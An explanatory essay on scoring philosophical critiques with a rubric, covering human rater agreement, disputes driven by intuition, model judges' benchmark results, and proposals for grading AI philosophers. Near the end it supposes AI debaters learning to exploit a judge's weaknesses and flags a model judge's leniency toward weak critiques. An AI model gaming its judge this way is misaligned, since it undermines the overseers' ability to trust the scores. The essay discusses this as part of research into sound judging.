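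A critique that just says the position is wrong gets a low score. Appeals to authority add nothing to a critique's strength, so "most philosophers think dualism is false" scores 0 as an objection to dualism. So Alice couldn't improve her objection by reporting that everybody Thomson asked agreed about the surgeon.

### An argument from "is" to "ought"

One position in the dataset is an argument meant to derive an "ought" from an "is", meaning a claim about what someone should do from facts alone. Many philosophers think this is impossible. According to the critique, the argument is logically valid, but its first premise already contains an "ought".

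A language model using the rubric gave this critique 0.9 for strength times centrality, 1.0 for both clarity and single issue, and 0.9 overall. It gave 0 for dead weight, on the grounds that conceding the argument's validity helps show exactly what the critique is attacking.

A simpler argument with the same flaw is that people ought to keep their promises, Smith promised to pay Jones, and therefore Smith ought to pay Jones. A judge can see the flaw just by reading the first premise, without deciding whether people really ought to keep their promises. She could even believe that some other argument gets from "is" to "ought" and still agree that this one fails, so scoring the argument here avoids the contested question completely.

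### How far the raters agreed

To compare two sets of ratings, the team used a weighted average of the differences between them, in which the overall score counts for half. Four people rated the same 52 critiques, and two others rated some of them. They then discussed their disagreements for seven or eight hours, with instructions not to change a rating merely because others disagreed. Before the discussion, each person's ratings were on average 0.08 to 0.13 away from the group's final average. Afterwards they were 0.06 to 0.07 away. (Part of this narrowing is automatic, because the final average is made up of the final ratings.)

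The discussions reduced most of the large disagreements to 0.3 or less between any two people. Most of these disagreements came from reading the texts differently or from different views about how much detail a refutation needs, which people can often settle by talking. For one critique, raters largely agreed about its strength even though they disagreed about whether its conclusion was correct. The approach needs this kind of agreement, although one critique is not much evidence that raters can reach it.

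Three large disagreements remained. One was about how to interpret a text, another was about how convincing an imagined case was, and the third was about whether a consideration was already "priced in", meaning that anyone who held the position would know about it and still hold the position. The team concluded that rating arguments instead of conclusions can make the judgements much less subjective but not wholly objective.

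These raters may also agree more than most people would, because the four who rated the most all work on the project at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. When Helen De Cruz asked philosophers of religion and theologians to rate arguments for and against the existence of God, theists rated the arguments for it as stronger than atheists did, and the arguments against it as weaker. Neither group necessarily rated unfairly, since people who find an argument strong are more likely to accept its conclusion. But a developer can't assume that an argument's score is independent of the rater's position.

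### When the criticism is itself an intuition

Unlike the "is" and "ought" critique, Alice's objection to act utilitarianism succeeds only if the surgeon acts wrongly. To say how strong the objection is, a judge therefore seems to need a view on whether the surgeon acts wrongly, which the new question was supposed to avoid.

Other ways of scoring arguments have the same difficulty. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) uses a model judge to compare moral arguments on 15 dimensions. One is cogency, which requires premises that are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to draw it. A judge can check relevance and sufficiency by assuming the premises are true. But to decide whether a premise is acceptable, meaning "rationally worthy of belief", the judge has to assess the premise itself. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) has a model judge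 score how well a response's reasoning supports its recommendation, with instructions not to reward or penalise the stance it takes. That may stop the judge from favouring conclusions it agrees with. But one of the premises in the surgeon debate is also a stance, so deciding whether that premise is acceptable still means judging a stance.

A good example in the dataset is the position that lack of money doesn't make people less free, only less able to use their freedom, because only active interference by others can make someone unfree. The critique describes one person born without legs and another whose legs were removed at birth by a government that picks babies for this arbitrarily. Its objection is that it seems counterintuitive to call the first free to walk but unable to, and the second unfree to walk, when both have lived with the same limitation for almost their whole lives.

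This was the imagined case on which the raters couldn't agree. Their scores show where the disagreement lies:

| Item | Cooper | Kastner | Nguyen | Oesterheld | Does the score depend on the intuition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | No |
| Strength | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.83 | Yes |
| Correctness | 0.34 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.95 | Yes |
| Clarity | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | No |
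| Dead weight | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | No |
| Single issue | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | No |
| Overall | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.78 | Yes, because it starts from strength |

All four can see that the critique is central, because the position fails if people can be unfree without anyone interfering. They agree almost as closely that the critique is clear and stays on topic, but they disagree about its strength and correctness, and therefore about its overall quality.

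When a critique claims that something is intuitive, raters using the rubric should judge correctness by combining their own intuition with a guess about the average person's. This merges two of the six leaf questions, whether this judge has the intuition and whether most people do.

For an argument from a case, the strength score can be little more than the rater's confidence in the verdict. According to the rubric, a strength of *s* means that someone who had fully accepted the claims under attack should lower their confidence in them from 1 to 1 − *s*. Suppose a rater is certain that act utilitarianism implies that the surgeon should operate, and thinks there is a probability *w* that operating is wrong. If it is wrong, the theory is false, and otherwise the objection achieves nothing. The strength of the objection is therefore

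*s* = *w*.

The objection is aimed at the whole theory, so its centrality is 1 and the product is also *w*. A rater who is 90% sure that operating is wrong should give about 0.9, and one who is 10% sure should give about 0.1, even if they agree about everything else in the argument. A developer who averaged their scores would get 0.5, just as if the judges had voted on claim 2.

A defender of the rubric could reply that raters have to imagine someone who finds the position compelling, so they can set their own views aside and estimate how much the case would move that person. This might explain how people with opposite conclusions can give similar scores. But the score would then be a prediction about a reader and would depend on which reader the rater imagined. A student who has just heard of utilitarianism might give it up after hearing about the surgeon, while a philosopher who has defended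 it for 30 years would not. *ArgBench* (2026), a collection of tests of how well models handle arguments, also notes that an argument's quality often depends on its audience.

The experienced utilitarian also brings back the problem of how much an objection should count when a position's supporters already know about it. The raters faced this problem with a proposal that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, moving households by force if quotas fail. The critique says that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live, but anyone who proposes forced relocation presumably knows that it limits people's choices. The four raters gave the critique strengths of 0.20, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.70. Most utilitarian philosophers similarly know about the surgeon case and have decided to accept what their theory implies. Bob can say that the case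 therefore gives them no new reason to change their minds. Alice can answer that they may know about the objection without having a good reply to it.

Raters also have to decide how much of the wider debate to consider. One position in the dataset is that choosing an embryo that will become a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn baby. The critique relies on person-affecting views, on which, roughly, an act is bad only if it is bad for somebody. The deaf child would not otherwise have existed, so nobody is worse off. Many people find this intuitive, and the critique seems fairly strong at first. But person-affecting views have implications that many people find unacceptable, and a rater who takes these into account should give the critique a lower score. The raters tried to strike a balance but didn't always agree on how much weight to give these implications. In a recursive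 debate, the score could therefore depend on which arguments the judge had already heard.

The team acknowledges much of this. Some positions depend entirely on a contentious claim, such as that God exists, and some critiques just deny it, so raters have to take a side. The raters also say that their intuitions influenced their scores for arguments based on imagined cases. They found this a much smaller source of disagreement than differences of interpretation, but add that other raters might find otherwise. Differing intuitions probably matter more in recursive debate, because the debaters can settle questions of interpretation in earlier rounds and leave the judge with the intuition.

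### Models as raters

The July 2026 version includes results for models released up to August 2025. The main test uses pairs of critiques of the same position. If a model ranks the worse one higher, it receives a penalty equal to the difference between the human scores. Random ratings give an average penalty of 0.173. GPT-5 did best with 0.080, followed by o3-pro with 0.083 and Claude Opus 4.1 with 0.090. Newer and larger models from the same company generally did better than older and smaller ones.

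Letting these models reason at length before answering made little difference. The penalty fell from 0.090 to 0.086 for Claude Opus 4.1 and rose from 0.098 to 0.112 for Claude Sonnet 4, both within the margin of error. The team's best guess was that developers had trained this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, and that it didn't carry over to this task. Reasoning may help newer models more. In a small test described in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, from August 2026, the penalty for Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 0.065 to 0.050 when it wrote out its reasoning.

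Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports results on the enlarged dataset as the correlation between a model's overall scores and the human average, multiplied by 100. The best achievable score is about 85 because the human ratings are noisy. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that models will start to approach this limit around August 2027.

But some of the difference between raters isn't noise. In the example of the two people without legs, Cooper's score for strength was less than half of anyone else's, and the difference remained after discussion. Cooper has rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques, most of them without a second rater. A model that matched the ratings perfectly would therefore have learned one philosopher's intuitions along with her skill at judging arguments.

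A judge that scores arguments also has to resist debaters who learn what earns a high score. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* tested Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model, on critiques that the human expert had scored 0.1 or less. Qwen gave at least 0.9 to 29% of the model-written critiques and 10% of the human-written ones. In the Counterexample Game, the model judge was also more lenient than Drucker and Mahowald's human raters. Some of Qwen's leniency may come from the dataset, because the team had used model judges to filter the model-written critiques. After training on the human ratings, Qwen gave none of these weak critiques 0.9 or more, and most of its improvement remained when the critiques were reworded.

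This is encouraging for flaws that the experts can recognise. But nobody has yet trained debaters against such a judge, and according to the post, they would probably find many ways to exploit its weaknesses. Checking the judge against more expert ratings could reveal some of these weaknesses. But if Alice learned to choose cases that appealed to the judge's intuitions, experts who shared those intuitions couldn't tell that she was exploiting a weakness.

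### Grading skill without grading agreement

Bentham's Bulldog proposes grading AI philosophers this way, not just single arguments. Under this "escalating ladder" plan, human philosophers grade AI systems on how well they reason, not on whether they reach the right answers. Developers then modify the systems to get better grades, until the systems reason somewhat better than most human philosophers. These systems grade the next generation, which grades the one after it, and so on. The plan assumes that people can recognise better philosophy than they can produce. For example, it is easier to see that Parfit's work is very good than to produce work as good.

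The graders can't ignore conclusions altogether. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that a sufficiently wrong answer, such as that the Earth is flat, is evidence of bad reasoning. Some critics of utilitarianism would say the same of the conclusion that the surgeon should kill his patient. So the graders have to decide which conclusions are bad enough to count against the reasoning, and for moral conclusions they would have to rely partly on intuition. If the first graders lean slightly towards one side, each generation could pass that preference on to the next and perhaps strengthen it.

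Even perfectly neutral grading might not lead to the truth. Bentham's Bulldog admits that the ideal Kantian philosopher may be neither better nor worse than the ideal utilitarian. (Kantians hold, roughly, that we must not do some things to people even to get better results.) More skilled systems could then never converge. Bentham's Bulldog thinks it is far from obvious that this would happen, because a competent enough biologist can see that the theory of evolution is true, and a competent enough philosopher may see that some moral theory is true.

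The comparison with biology is weak here. Biologists who disagree can examine the same fossils and genes, and that evidence can prove some of them wrong. The Kantian and the utilitarian already know all the facts of the surgeon case, and each can explain the other's reaction. Bentham's Bulldog also argues that if philosophical skill were purely a matter of form, people couldn't know as much philosophy as they do. One of the examples is that average utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by average well-being, is false. Philosophers reject that theory largely because of what it implies about imagined cases. If they know it is false, good intuitions are part of philosophical skill, and nobody can grade that skill fully without judging intuitions.

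Developers can at least grade consistency without taking sides. In a second test, ACCoRD, Cooper and colleagues ask separate copies of a model for related probabilities and check that they fit together. For example, "A and B" can't be more likely than A alone. Bentham's Bulldog warns, however, that careful reasoning may only make beliefs more coherent, so someone who starts with the wrong intuitions may end up consistent but mistaken.

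The plan tries to detect truth by training several different systems and trusting them where they agree. Their agreement is weaker evidence because they all learned from much the same human writing. The plan gives no answer where they disagree, and David Lewis thought that some philosophical disputes would remain unresolved. According to a University of Manchester (2017) page about one of his letters, he thought such disputes have no agreed evidence or method by which one side could convince the other, and that the best each person can do is bring their own opinions into equilibrium.

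In *Philosophical Scepticism and the Aims of Philosophy*, Beebee (2018) accepts that philosophers can't know many of the substantive claims they make. She suggests that philosophy should aim to find equilibria that "can withstand examination" instead of knowledge. Scoring arguments suits that aim well because it can show which versions of utilitarianism and of its rivals survive the best objections. If versions of both survive, a developer can infer from their high scores that their defenders have reasoned well, but not whether the surgeon may operate.
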